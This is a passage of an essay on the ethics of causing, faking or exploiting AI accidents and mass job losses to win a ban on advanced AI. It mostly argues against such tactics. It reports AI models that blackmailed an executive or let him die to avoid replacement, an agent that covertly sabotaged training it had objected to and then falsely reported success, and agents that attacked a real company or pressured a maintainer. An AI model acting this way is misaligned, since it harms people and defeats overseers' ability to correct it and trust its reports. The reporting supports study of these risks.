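There may be a precedent for this. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, and suggested that he wanted to revive support for his struggling vaccine programme. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence did not prove the letters' origin. The letters caused widespread alarm.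 Spending on biodefence rose several-fold, and many more laboratories began to handle dangerous germs. The Government Accountability Office later warned that this expansion had increased the risk of a laboratory accident.

### The most optimistic person decides

Someone committed to expected-value reasoning might reply that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. On this view, a person whose best estimate is that *b* exceeds *h* by more than 1.25 in a million should act on it, just as doctors act on uncertain diagnoses.

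Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg identified a reason to distrust such estimates in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people could each do something that would affect everyone and would in fact be harmful. Each of them estimates its value independently, with some error. Only one of them has to act for it to happen, so the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate, not the average.

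If each person has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the act would do good, the chance that at least one of a group will reach that conclusion is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

where *n* is the number of people in the group. For one person this is 5 per cent. For 20 people it is 64 per cent, and for 100 it is over 99 per cent. The real errors would not be fully independent, because people who worry about AI read the same books and talk to one another, but the danger remains.

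Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to some extent to the rest of the group, for instance by following the majority. Anyone tempted to cause an AI accident should therefore ask why thousands of equally frightened people have not. Some lack the opportunity, and others may lack the nerve, but many have presumably judged that it would be wrong or would fail.

This argument does not rule out all lone action. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned the public on his own initiative, but other people could check what he said and ignore it if they disagreed, whereas nobody can undo an accident that has killed 10,000 people.

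### Is enough at stake?

Many moral philosophers would reject the act even if the calculation favoured it. Under the doctrine of double effect, the act is wrong because the deaths would be a means to the ban. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results, and its absolute forms forbid killing innocent people whatever the benefit.

Threshold deontologists are less strict. They agree that harming innocent people is wrong in ordinary cases, such as killing one person to save two, but they think it can be permissible when enough is at stake. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who defends a view of this kind, compares the prohibition to a dam that holds back water up to a certain height. Larry Alexander objects that any particular threshold would be arbitrary. If it were a thousand lives, killing an innocent person to save 999 people would be wrong, but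 it would become permissible if one more person were in danger.

Human extinction would be above any plausible threshold, but the threshold should apply to the difference the act makes, not to everything in danger. Otherwise anyone who thought humanity was at risk would be allowed to kill for a trivial improvement in its chances. Suppose a threshold deontologist requires an act to save a thousand lives for each life it takes. An accident that kills 10,000 people then has to save ten million on average, so it must lower the chance of extinction by 1.25 in a thousand, after accounting for every way the act might backfire. This is a thousand times the break-even figure.

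High stakes are also not enough to justify the harm. A plausible version of the view requires that the harm be necessary, have a good chance of achieving its purpose, and be the least harmful way to achieve it.

**Necessity.** The case for a deliberate accident assumes that people won't act without one. *Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this assumption about people in general and gives an example from its author's life. The author ignored the health risks of some bad habits until a routine blood test showed a high level of fat in the blood, then changed the habits almost at once. But this is a poor argument for a disaster, because the test result was enough to change the author's behavior without a heart attack.

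Another post, also called *Warning Shots*, argues that less harmful events like the Hugging Face attack, and deliberate efforts like the Statement on AI Risk, a 2023 open letter signed by many AI researchers and company heads, could eventually be enough to make governments act. It points out that politicians can wait for a first disaster with most dangers, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, so once they understand this they have a selfish reason to act early. This may be too hopeful, because no government banned research into more powerful AI in the months after the attack. But anyone who says that killing people is necessary has to show that persuasion will fail, and a few months of slow legislation are not enough evidence for that.

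A defender could answer that time is short. If no unplanned accident is likely before the point of no return, waiting for one may amount to giving up. But the defender would need to know roughly when that point will come, and that neither politics nor an unplanned accident will bring about a ban first.

**A good chance of success.** Even if each of the six links from an accident to a lower existential risk is fairly likely to hold, the whole chain may well fail. Fukushima shows that a government can act within months, but Germany already had a large party that wanted to close the reactors. Covid-19 is less encouraging. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* puts its toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths and cites it as a case of tremendous harm without an adequate preventive response. Governments could have stockpiled protective equipment, monitored wastewater for new diseases and installed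 better air filters, all of which are far less contentious than banning a profitable technology.

For a deliberate accident to work, the public must also not find out who caused it. If the chance of exposure were 5 per cent a year, the secret would have only a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, and Cappelen and colleagues want the ban to last for thousands. A mass killing would also lead to a much larger inquiry than the Hugging Face attack did, and METR was able to work out how many of OpenAI's agents had joined that attack.

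Exposure would leave AI safety campaigners worse off than before the accident. AI companies could say that their products had been safe until a fanatic misused them, and that the answer was to arrest fanatics. People would also suspect campaigners who had done nothing wrong. Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people with homemade bombs while campaigning against modern technology. The killings got his manifesto into the *Washington Post* but did not stop any technology. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, which opposes climate regulation, put his face on a billboard in Chicago to suggest that people who believed in global warming were like him. It took the billboard down within a day after protests, and some donors left. Kaczynski had no connection with climate campaigners. AI safety campaigners would find it much harder to dissociate themselves from someone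 who had killed for their cause.

**Less harmful options.** Researchers can show what a dangerous system can do without letting it hurt anyone, and campaigners can try to prevent accidents while preparing to use any that happen. Even faking an accident need not kill anyone, though it would deceive the public. These options might all fail, but someone who hasn't tried them can't claim that killing is a last resort.

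The proposal therefore passes the test of how much is at stake only if we assume a large net benefit that nobody has shown. On present evidence, it fails the other tests.

### Future generations and tiny probabilities

Longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do today, would say that far more than eight billion lives are at stake, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom calculated that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. If each counts as much as a life today, an accident that killed 10,000 people would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion.

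A future of that size depends on later generations surviving their own dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high in every century, humanity would survive about five more centuries on average. Ord expects the danger to fall if humanity gets through the present period. But the enormous benefit depends on lasting safety, and an accident that secured a thirty-year pause might only postpone the danger.

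Disasters that fall short of extinction also have long-term effects. In a 2015 post for Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead considered how catastrophes of different sizes might change humanity's future. A longtermist who counts every future benefit of an accident must also count its future harms, including any that governments might cause with the emergency powers they took after it.

Many people also doubt that tiny probabilities of vast value should determine how people act. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an astronomically large reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. By the same reasoning, anyone who claimed a one in a trillion chance of saving the future could justify causing ten thousand deaths.

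One solution is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in ten thousand. He took this to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such a man doesn't worry about. Under this rule, the break-even figure of 1.25 in a million would be treated as zero. But the rule has absurd results if people apply it to each act separately. A factory owner who ignored a one in 20,000 daily chance of an explosion would run a risk of nearly 17 per cent over ten years. Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), therefore argue that it may be worse to ignore small probabilities than to be guided by them.

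One can reject the deliberate accident without settling that dispute. Counting future generations multiplies the harm from backfiring by as much as it multiplies the benefit. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, an error of one in a billion in comparing *b* with *h* amounts to ten million lives. Larger stakes make it more important to know whether the act would raise or lower the risk, but no easier to find out. William MacAskill, one of the best-known longtermists, also argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that concern for the long term does not justify violating people's rights.

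### People who have not agreed to die

The victims have no say in these calculations. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for classing past atrocities as "endurable" because humanity as a whole could recover from them, and argues that this comes dangerously close to excusing the suffering of oppressed minorities. The same objection applies to a planned accident, since the planner would probably arrange to survive and the accident would be endurable only for the survivors.

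A planner who was also one of the victims would still lack the others' consent. Some people would rather accept the risks of AI than lose a treatment it might discover, and others think the risk of extinction is negligible. The planner would overrule all of them without the authority that a government can claim when it restricts a technology for everyone's protection.

### Whether anyone could know enough

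If we knew for certain that only one particular accident, which would kill 10,000 people, could save humanity from extinction, a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would have to cause it. Many threshold deontologists would permit it, but an absolutist would still refuse. So some moral theories permit causing an accident on purpose in at least one imaginable case.

Real decisions to sacrifice some people for others are made under uncertainty. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board. The court held that the state may not treat passengers as mere objects to save other people, and noted that officials would often have to decide without being sure what was happening on the plane. Those officials would at least have been tracking a particular aircraft, whereas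 someone planning an AI accident would have to predict the behaviour of an AI system, the public, several rival governments and all the researchers who might evade a ban.

Better evidence would not necessarily strengthen the planner's case. If it showed clearly that extinction was coming and that a ban would prevent it, the planner could take it to the governments whose agreement the ban needs. If those governments would ignore it, the planner would need a good reason to think they would respond wisely to an accident, rather than blame a saboteur or build a stronger AI for defence. Some governments might be unmoved by arguments and still react wisely to deaths, but the planner would be killing 10,000 people on a guess about politics.

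## Faked accidents and honest demonstrations of danger

People who want to frighten governments into banning AI research can try to do so without hurting anyone. Cappelen and colleagues mention in passing that people who want a ban might fake an accident to convince the public that AI is dangerous. Researchers can also stage a dangerous situation, watch what an AI system does in it, and publish the results. Unlike someone faking an accident, they disclose that they arranged the event.

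### Lying to the public

Suppose campaigners publish forged computer logs that show an AI system taking over a chemical plant and nearly releasing poison gas. Nothing happened at the plant, but horrified legislators pass a ban.

The campaigners are lying to the people they hope to save, who are also the people entitled to decide what to do about AI. The campaigners could argue that most people would lie to a murderer who asked where their friend was hiding, and that a lie to save humanity must be easier to justify than a lie to save one friend. But the murderer has no claim to an honest answer, because he wants it in order to do wrong. The campaigners are more like a doctor who falsely tells a smoker he has a tumour so that he will give up cigarettes. Even if she is right that smoking will kill him, she has taken over a decision that was his to make.

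The lie also wrongs people who oppose the ban, who could argue against a weak study but can hardly answer forged evidence that everyone believes is genuine. It wrongs them even if the campaigners are right about AI. A police officer who plants a knife on a real murderer still corrupts the trial, and the conviction may collapse if anyone finds out.

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that anyone tempted to lie for a good cause should first look for a truthful way to achieve the same goal, because liars tend to overestimate the good their lies will do. A campaigner with real evidence that AI is dangerous can show people that evidence instead of lying, and a campaigner without any should be less confident that a ban would justify the lie.

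A lie is much less serious than a killing, so a threshold deontologist would permit it with less at stake. Someone who knew that a lie would prevent extinction would have a strong case for telling it. But nobody faking an accident could know this, or even that nobody would get hurt. People might die in car crashes while fleeing a gas attack that never happened, and a government might wrongly blame a rival and retaliate.

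### An attack that never happened

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese boats attacked the *Maddox*, an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. Within hours the commander on the scene cabled that many of the reports looked doubtful and that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain them. President Johnson ordered air strikes anyway, and his officials told Congress that the attack had certainly taken place. On 7 August Congress passed a resolution, similar to one officials had drafted months earlier, that authorised him to use force in South-East Asia. Nobody in the House and only two senators voted against it.

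There had been no second attack. The first reports seem to have been an honest mistake, but officials then hid how weak the evidence was. Senate hearings in 1968 cast doubt on their account. In 2005 the National Security Agency released a study by one of its historians, Robert Hanyok, who concluded that intelligence officers had left out most of the intercepted messages that contradicted the official account.

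Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971, but the war continued because the United States had been fighting for years and could not easily withdraw. In 1973, Congress passed a law to limit presidents' power to wage war without its approval. Between 1964 and 1974, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government most of the time fell from about three quarters to just over a third, though the war itself and Watergate probably did far more to cause this than the Tonkin affair.

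An AI ban based on a faked accident would be easier to undo, since companies could resume their research as soon as the law allowed it. They would also have good reason to look for evidence that the accident was faked. A company responsible for a real accident may want to hide its records, but a falsely blamed company would want to publish them to prove that its system had done nothing. The campaigners could avoid this by blaming an unidentified AI, but then nobody could be sure that an AI was responsible.

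Exposure would also make people less likely to believe later warnings. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that current AI systems are very dangerous. She expects to hear of an alarming incident with a probability of 0.5 if they are and 0.05 if they aren't. When she hears of one, her estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

Now suppose she has learned that campaigners fake incidents, so she thinks she would have a 0.3 chance of hearing about one even if AI were safe. The same news should then raise her estimate only to about 0.16. These numbers are invented, but some people already have this kind of suspicion. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to shape regulation to its own advantage through "fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.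 Anyone who agreed with him would feel vindicated if they caught a different group faking an accident.

### Models that chose blackmail

The best-known honest demonstration is a set of tests that Anthropic published in June 2025. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, an AI that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, an executive, is about to replace it with another system and is having an affair. The researchers never told the models to blackmail Kyle, but they wrote the emails so that honest alternatives looked hopeless. For example, colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and nobody could reach the rest of the board.

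They ran each version 100 times per model. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail: replacement only | Let Kyle die: replacement and conflicting goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 94% |
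| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

In the first version, the researchers had also told the model to serve American interests, a goal the company was about to abandon. In the last version, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and Alex could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Anthropic called this version "extremely contrived". No model resorted to blackmail when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or use their private affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 per cent to 37 per cent.

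Later experiments used situations closer to the work AI agents now do. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional AI laboratory where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent. The team plans to train away some of a model's ability to describe its own internal states, and the project leader has overruled Gemini's objection. In one run, Gemini secretly replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so that the training appeared to work but changed nothing, and reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked detailed questions.

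Gemini interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. With so few runs, its true rate of covert sabotage could plausibly be from about a third to three quarters. The other 11 models interfered covertly in one of 220 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results, because they had searched for scenarios in which particular models would fail.

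### The objection that the tests were artificial

In 2026 Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science council, called the blackmail study irresponsible. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had revised their instructions more than 200 times to get a headline, and had left blackmail as the only logical result. He added that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test in the year since.

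The first part of this is largely fair. Anthropic acknowledged that it had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more often, but did not say how many times. The 96 per cent rate is therefore almost no guide to how often Claude would blackmail a real employer. But the researchers had not adjusted the prompts for the other companies' models, and most of those resorted to blackmail too. Blackmail was also not the only logical result. Alex could have accepted its replacement, and Claude Haiku 3.5 blackmailed Kyle in only 10 per cent of runs, although models that did not blackmail him sometimes tried to stop him in other ways.

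The claim about real life has become harder to defend. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that submitted code to a public software project. When the volunteer in charge rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. This was close to blackmail, and nobody had staged it.

Another worry is that the models knew they were in a test. In 500 runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider this possibility before acting. The model used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the roughly 107 runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the roughly 324 in which it concluded that it was in a test. This suggests that an obviously artificial test may make a model look safer than it is. But the beliefs a model writes down may not drive its behaviour, and Gemini's results point slightly the other way. Gemini hid its sabotage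 in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in four of the other eight.

Anthropic has since offered an explanation that partly supports the critics. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in science fiction would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude. This makes the behaviour look less like a settled plan to survive, but it is not very reassuring, because an agent with access to a real company's email could also mistake unusual events for the start of such a story.

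### Fixing the demonstrated fault

A demonstration, like an accident, is a weaker argument for a ban if engineers can fix the fault. Researchers who can reproduce a fault at will can also practise removing it. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic's models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, no longer resort to blackmail in the test.

Kutasov and colleagues describe how they did this. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own dilemmas, worked equally well and seemed to improve the model's behaviour more widely.

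They warn that training a model on situations very similar to the test can hide a problem without solving it. The model learns to pass the test but still misbehaves elsewhere, and researchers lose a way to detect the problem. An official who hears that the blackmail rate is now zero could easily miss this. The new failures that Lynch and colleagues found are better evidence to show that official than the original test, because they suggest that removing one kind of misbehaviour does not remove the rest.

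### The effect on politicians and the public

The blackmail tests got plenty of attention. Fox 5 DC's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* notes that Elon Musk, whose company's model was among those tested, replied "Yikes".

 

Fortune (2025) covered the tests on 23 June and called the original experiment "highly engineered". Two days later, a House committee held a hearing on AI and China. According to thezvi's blog post *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Representative Neal Dunn asked about the blackmail, and Jack Clark of Anthropic told him that testing would help to deal with such risks. Dunn thanked him but said he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better".

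Fear did not make the committee want to slow down. In the hearing transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Representative Johnson says the testimony has probably scared many members, then concludes, "We have got to win." Clark also told the committee that Anthropic's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology. A company that sells AI is in an awkward position to demonstrate its dangers, because critics can call the warning self-interested and supporters can hear it as a reason to buy the safer product.

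The hearing may have had a slower effect. Representative Nathaniel Moran used it to ask about AI systems that do their own research. A year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he and Representative Ted Lieu proposed the "kill switch" bill that Lieu's office describes. Moran might have proposed the bill without the hearing, but he did not have to learn about the subject during an emergency.

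There is little direct evidence on whether laboratory demonstrations change public opinion. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people leaned towards safety-first regulation, but it surveyed them only once, so it can't show what had persuaded them. The most similar experiments tested news headlines. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Reading a headline differs from watching a model misbehave, and a change in survey answers may not last or affect how people vote.

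Sceptics may be hard to persuade. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who disagreed about AI risk looked for findings that would change their minds. One of the most important would have been an evaluator discovering that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even that would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the risk only from about 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent.

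A warning can also influence politicians without any experiment. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, soon after the Hugging Face attack, "jolted awake" some lawmakers.

### Preparing a convincing warning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt rules that don't work if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. A good demonstration would ease the dilemma by providing some of the evidence before the harm occurs.

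*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists some 400 questions for researchers. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Their questions include how to set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots without being dangerous, and which kinds of evidence would persuade which decision-makers, since people interpret the same evidence differently. They do not answer these questions, but they suggest some approaches, including building "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault so that researchers can study it, and setting up several layers of security that would catch a model trying to escape.

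A model organism is fairly safe, but a sceptic can say that it misbehaves because somebody trained it to. An escape attempt that nobody had planned would be much more convincing, but its safety would depend on the security working. The blackmail tests fall between the two, since the researchers designed the situation but not the response.

### Safe demonstrations and persuasive ones

An honest demonstration avoids the main objections to a faked accident if the researchers disclose how they arranged it. Besides describing the worst case, they should report how many versions they tried and how often the model behaved well. Anthropic published its code and said that no real people were involved. If it had leaked Alex's threat as a genuine email, the experiment would have been a faked accident.

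The public may not hear the qualifications that researchers disclose. Fox Business quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs a Google Cloud advisory board, as saying that every model had burrowed into systems it had no permission to enter. But in the blackmail tests, the researchers had given the models access to the email. Researchers can't control what other people say about their work, but they can describe the artificial parts of the set-up in the first paragraph and correct exaggerations that help their cause.

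They also need to contain the experiment and keep outsiders safe. Using a fictional company does this well, because Alex's emails go nowhere. OpenAI's test in July 2026 wasn't contained, and its agents attacked a real company. That incident led to a bill within days, but this doesn't show that a demonstration has to go wrong before politicians act. AI had also become much more capable since the blackmail tests, and more politicians were already worried, so the presence of a victim can't fully explain the difference in the response.

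Precautions do make a demonstration less persuasive, because sceptics can cite each one as a reason to doubt the danger. But some demonstrations have been both safe and vivid. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory sent commands to the controls of a large diesel generator that they were free to destroy, and made it shake, smoke and break down. A video of the test was shown on television that September and became a standard illustration of what a cyberattack could do to a power grid. The authorities urged utilities to protect their equipment, though many were slow to do so. An AI demonstration of this kind might also lead to better defences rather than a ban.

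A demonstration can also surprise people without being dishonest. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails after telling them to expect such tests. A legislature could agree to an unannounced exercise in which an AI attacked a copy of its own network. Members would feel some of the alarm of a real attack, but they would have consented to the deception and would learn the truth within hours.

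Sceptics could also help design the test. If Sacks described in advance a situation that he considered realistic, and independent evaluators ran it without adjusting the prompts, he could not dismiss a bad result as the product of 200 revisions. If the models behaved well, the people hoping for a warning would have to accept that result too.

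## Using mass job losses to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather not rely on accidents, real or staged. They expect AI to put many people out of work before it threatens to kill them, and they want the AI safety community to use the resulting anger to win a ban. An AI company would find it much harder to dismiss ten million job losses as a glitch than to dismiss a deadly malfunction that way. Unemployment is also a harm that most societies already allow employers to cause.

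### From lost jobs to a ban

The strategy depends on AI eliminating jobs quickly. Economists disagree about AI's long-run effect on jobs and wages, but people need time to find new work, and more time if they have to retrain because their old skills are no longer wanted. If AI replaced workers in many sectors at once, unemployment would rise before they could adjust. Some might not try to retrain, because they would expect AI to take the next job before they finished.

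Sterri and Skjelbred expect the anger to spread beyond the unions to small businesses facing ruin, and to workers in countries where the layoffs have not started but clearly will. Labour movements are much larger than the AI safety community and may be better at coordinating across borders. They would demand that governments freeze AI at a level where it can't threaten jobs. The freeze would incidentally stop anyone from building an AI that could destroy humanity.

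They think slow displacement would not have this effect. If AI took a few jobs at a time, new sectors would absorb some of the workers and governments would calm the rest with small concessions. People who lost their jobs might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills, and would not see what they had in common with others.

Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban may have reason to speed up automation and to oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They compare this to the old socialist dilemma of whether to oppose reforms that help workers but make capitalism easier to tolerate.

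But pain can also make people give up. Sterri and Skjelbred predict "anticipatory helplessness" among workers who see no point in retraining, an idea they base on learned helplessness, a psychological state of inaction. In the early 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. They found that most of the unemployed had become resigned and were reading less and taking less part in politics. Someone with unemployment benefits may be better able to join a campaign than someone about to lose their home, so campaigners may not have to choose between helping workers and winning a ban.

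### Harm through competition

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is ethically dubious, but consider it less so than relying on accidents. They argue that people generally accept harming others through automation, largely because it promises to benefit almost everyone in the long run. They cite the philosopher Joseph Heath for a standard assumption in business ethics that a firm may replace workers with machines when this is profitable, if it treats the workers properly, for instance by giving them notice. Business ethics has no similar assumption that a firm may cause a disaster.

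The idea that it is permissible to harm others by competing with them is much older. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's loss. He held that the losers have no right to protection from this kind of suffering unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

This permission less clearly covers someone who wants the losers to suffer. In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), a barber in Minnesota complained that a rich banker had opened a rival barber shop purely to ruin him. The state's supreme court held that taking a rival's customers is normally fair competition, but that the rival can sue if someone does it only to destroy him, without seeking a profit. In 1895, however, Britain's House of Lords had held that a landowner named Pickles was entitled to drain the water under his land whatever his reasons. He had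 apparently done it to make the city of Bradford buy him out.

Even if the judges in Pickles's case were right, their ruling would protect only part of the strategy. A company that replaces its clerks with AI to save money is engaged in trade. The rules of fair competition don't justify lobbying against unemployment benefits to make the clerks angrier, because a campaigner who does this isn't engaged in trade. Like the regulator who hopes for an accident, the campaigner wants people to suffer because their suffering will be politically useful.

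The appeal to long-run benefits is also weakened by the strategy's aim, which is to stop AI from advancing. People usually accept that a weaver may lose her job to automation because cheaper cloth and new industries will eventually leave her, or at least her children, better off. Under this strategy, workers would bear the harms of the transition, and the ban would then prevent many of the benefits that were supposed to justify them. Sterri and Skjelbred could reply that survival is enough of a benefit, but someone who caused an accident could give the same defence.

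Unemployment can also kill. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) studied men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs, and estimated that their death rate just after the layoff was 50 to 100 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Suppose ten million people lose their jobs, and four in every thousand of them would normally die in a year. If their death rate rose by half for one year, the extra deaths would number

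10,000,000 × 0.004 × 0.5 = 20,000

The true figure could be much lower, since many people who lose their jobs to AI may be younger than the men in Pennsylvania. Still, if the job losses came fast enough, they might kill as many people as an accident that nobody would consider permitting.

A milder version of the strategy avoids most of these objections. Campaigners could leave the pace of automation to others, help the workers who lose their jobs, and ask those workers to support a ban on more powerful AI. This would be like preparing for an accident without making one more likely.

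### The Luddites and the petrol pumps

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the strategy would work, because they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on a form of automation. In the best-known attempt, which began in 1811, English textile workers called Luddites broke into workshops and smashed the machines they blamed for lower wages and lost work. The government sent in thousands of soldiers, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry continued to mechanise.

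Some earlier protests did better. According to Karl Marx's *Capital*, riots by ribbon weavers forced the town council of Leiden to prohibit a loom that wove several ribbons at once. An imperial edict banned the loom throughout Germany in 1685, and Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. A ban of eighty years would be long enough for Sterri and Skjelbred, but the German ban did not stop people elsewhere from using the loom. The Dutch had permitted it, with conditions, since 1661.

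Cappelen and colleagues do mention one success, New Jersey's law against drivers pumping their own petrol, which they say was inspired by worries about automation. But the main campaigners for the law were business owners. The dispute began in the late 1940s, when Irving Reingold let customers at his Hackensack station fill their own tanks and, according to Michigan Public (2022), charged them 19 cents a gallon instead of 22. His competitors tried to intimidate him, and somebody shot at his station from a passing car, according to The Conversation. When that failed, the competitors lobbied for a ban, citing safety and jobs, and it became law in 1949. This fits Sterri and Skjelbred's hope that threatened businesses will join the workers, though here the businesses led.

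The law has also outlasted the support of the station owners' association, which had long backed it but stopped after its members struggled to find attendants during the pandemic. Knee Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) estimates that about 7,000 people work as attendants. In a 2022 poll, nearly three quarters of the state's residents still opposed lifting the ban, and the governor had said in 2019 that trying to lift it would be "political suicide". Once people are used to a ban, they may defend it for reasons that the lawmakers who passed it never considered.

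However, nearly half of American states had similar laws in the late 1960s, and only New Jersey still has a statewide ban. Other states could drop their bans without affecting New Jersey's, whereas a ban on dangerous AI could fail if one large country abandoned it. New Jersey's ban also costs drivers little. When Oregon partly lifted its own ban in 2018, petrol prices fell by about 4.4 cents a gallon. That saving is a much weaker incentive to drop a ban than the profits from advanced AI.

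### Borders and dependence

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that unrest does not cross borders. Angry workers might persuade European governments to ban AI development, but they would have little influence in Washington or Beijing, and countries without a ban could expect to grow faster. If two equal economies grew at 2 and 4 per cent a year, the faster one would be about 47 per cent larger after twenty years, a gap that a government with a ban would find hard to ignore.

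Sterri and Skjelbred could answer that the unrest doesn't have to spread across borders if AI causes it everywhere at about the same time. There are some signs of this in China. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a sharp rise in fear of AI unemployment among ordinary people and, as far as outsiders can tell, among senior officials, who are also worried about the public's fear. Lawfare reports that in 2024, after taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against the technology company Baidu's driverless taxis, the authorities stopped approving new vehicles and blocked the service from expanding to more cities. The freeze lasted several months and did not stop research. China allows no independent trade unions, so an international labour movement would have no counterpart to work with there. Any restraint would have to come from a government that feared unrest, and that government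 could protect jobs while letting its laboratories continue AI research.

The other difficulty is the point of no return, past which people depend on AI too much to withdraw it. The fast automation that the strategy relies on to make people angry also makes them more dependent on AI. When a firm dismisses half of its accountants, the rest need the software to do everyone's work and may oppose a ban that their former colleagues support. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure whether the extra support for a ban would outweigh the extra dependence. A ban that left existing systems running would reduce the problem, but the dismissed accountants would have less reason to fight for it because it would not give them their jobs back.

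### Authoritarian backlash and secrecy

Sterri and Skjelbred themselves worry that mass unemployment might increase the number of skilled people willing to use AI for atrocities. It might also bring authoritarian governments to power and raise tensions between countries, which would make an international ban harder to negotiate and other disasters, such as nuclear war, more likely.

Nobody can be sure which political movements will gain from economic anger. Sterri and Skjelbred cite Gary King and colleagues (2008), who found that unemployed German voters tended to turn to the Communists during the Depression, while self-employed people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who had suffered but were unlikely to become unemployed, moved disproportionately to the Nazis. Small business owners are among the allies that Sterri and Skjelbred hope to win for a ban.

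The need for secrecy is another weakness, as it would be for people who let an accident happen in order to campaign on it. One part of the safety community would have to hasten the layoffs while another organised the people laid off, and Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether anyone could do this without the public finding out. If a union learned that its new allies had worked to get its members laid off, it would probably expel them and might also distrust their warnings about extinction. Companies could also quote the published proposal against campaigners who had never followed it.

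### Jobs in 2026

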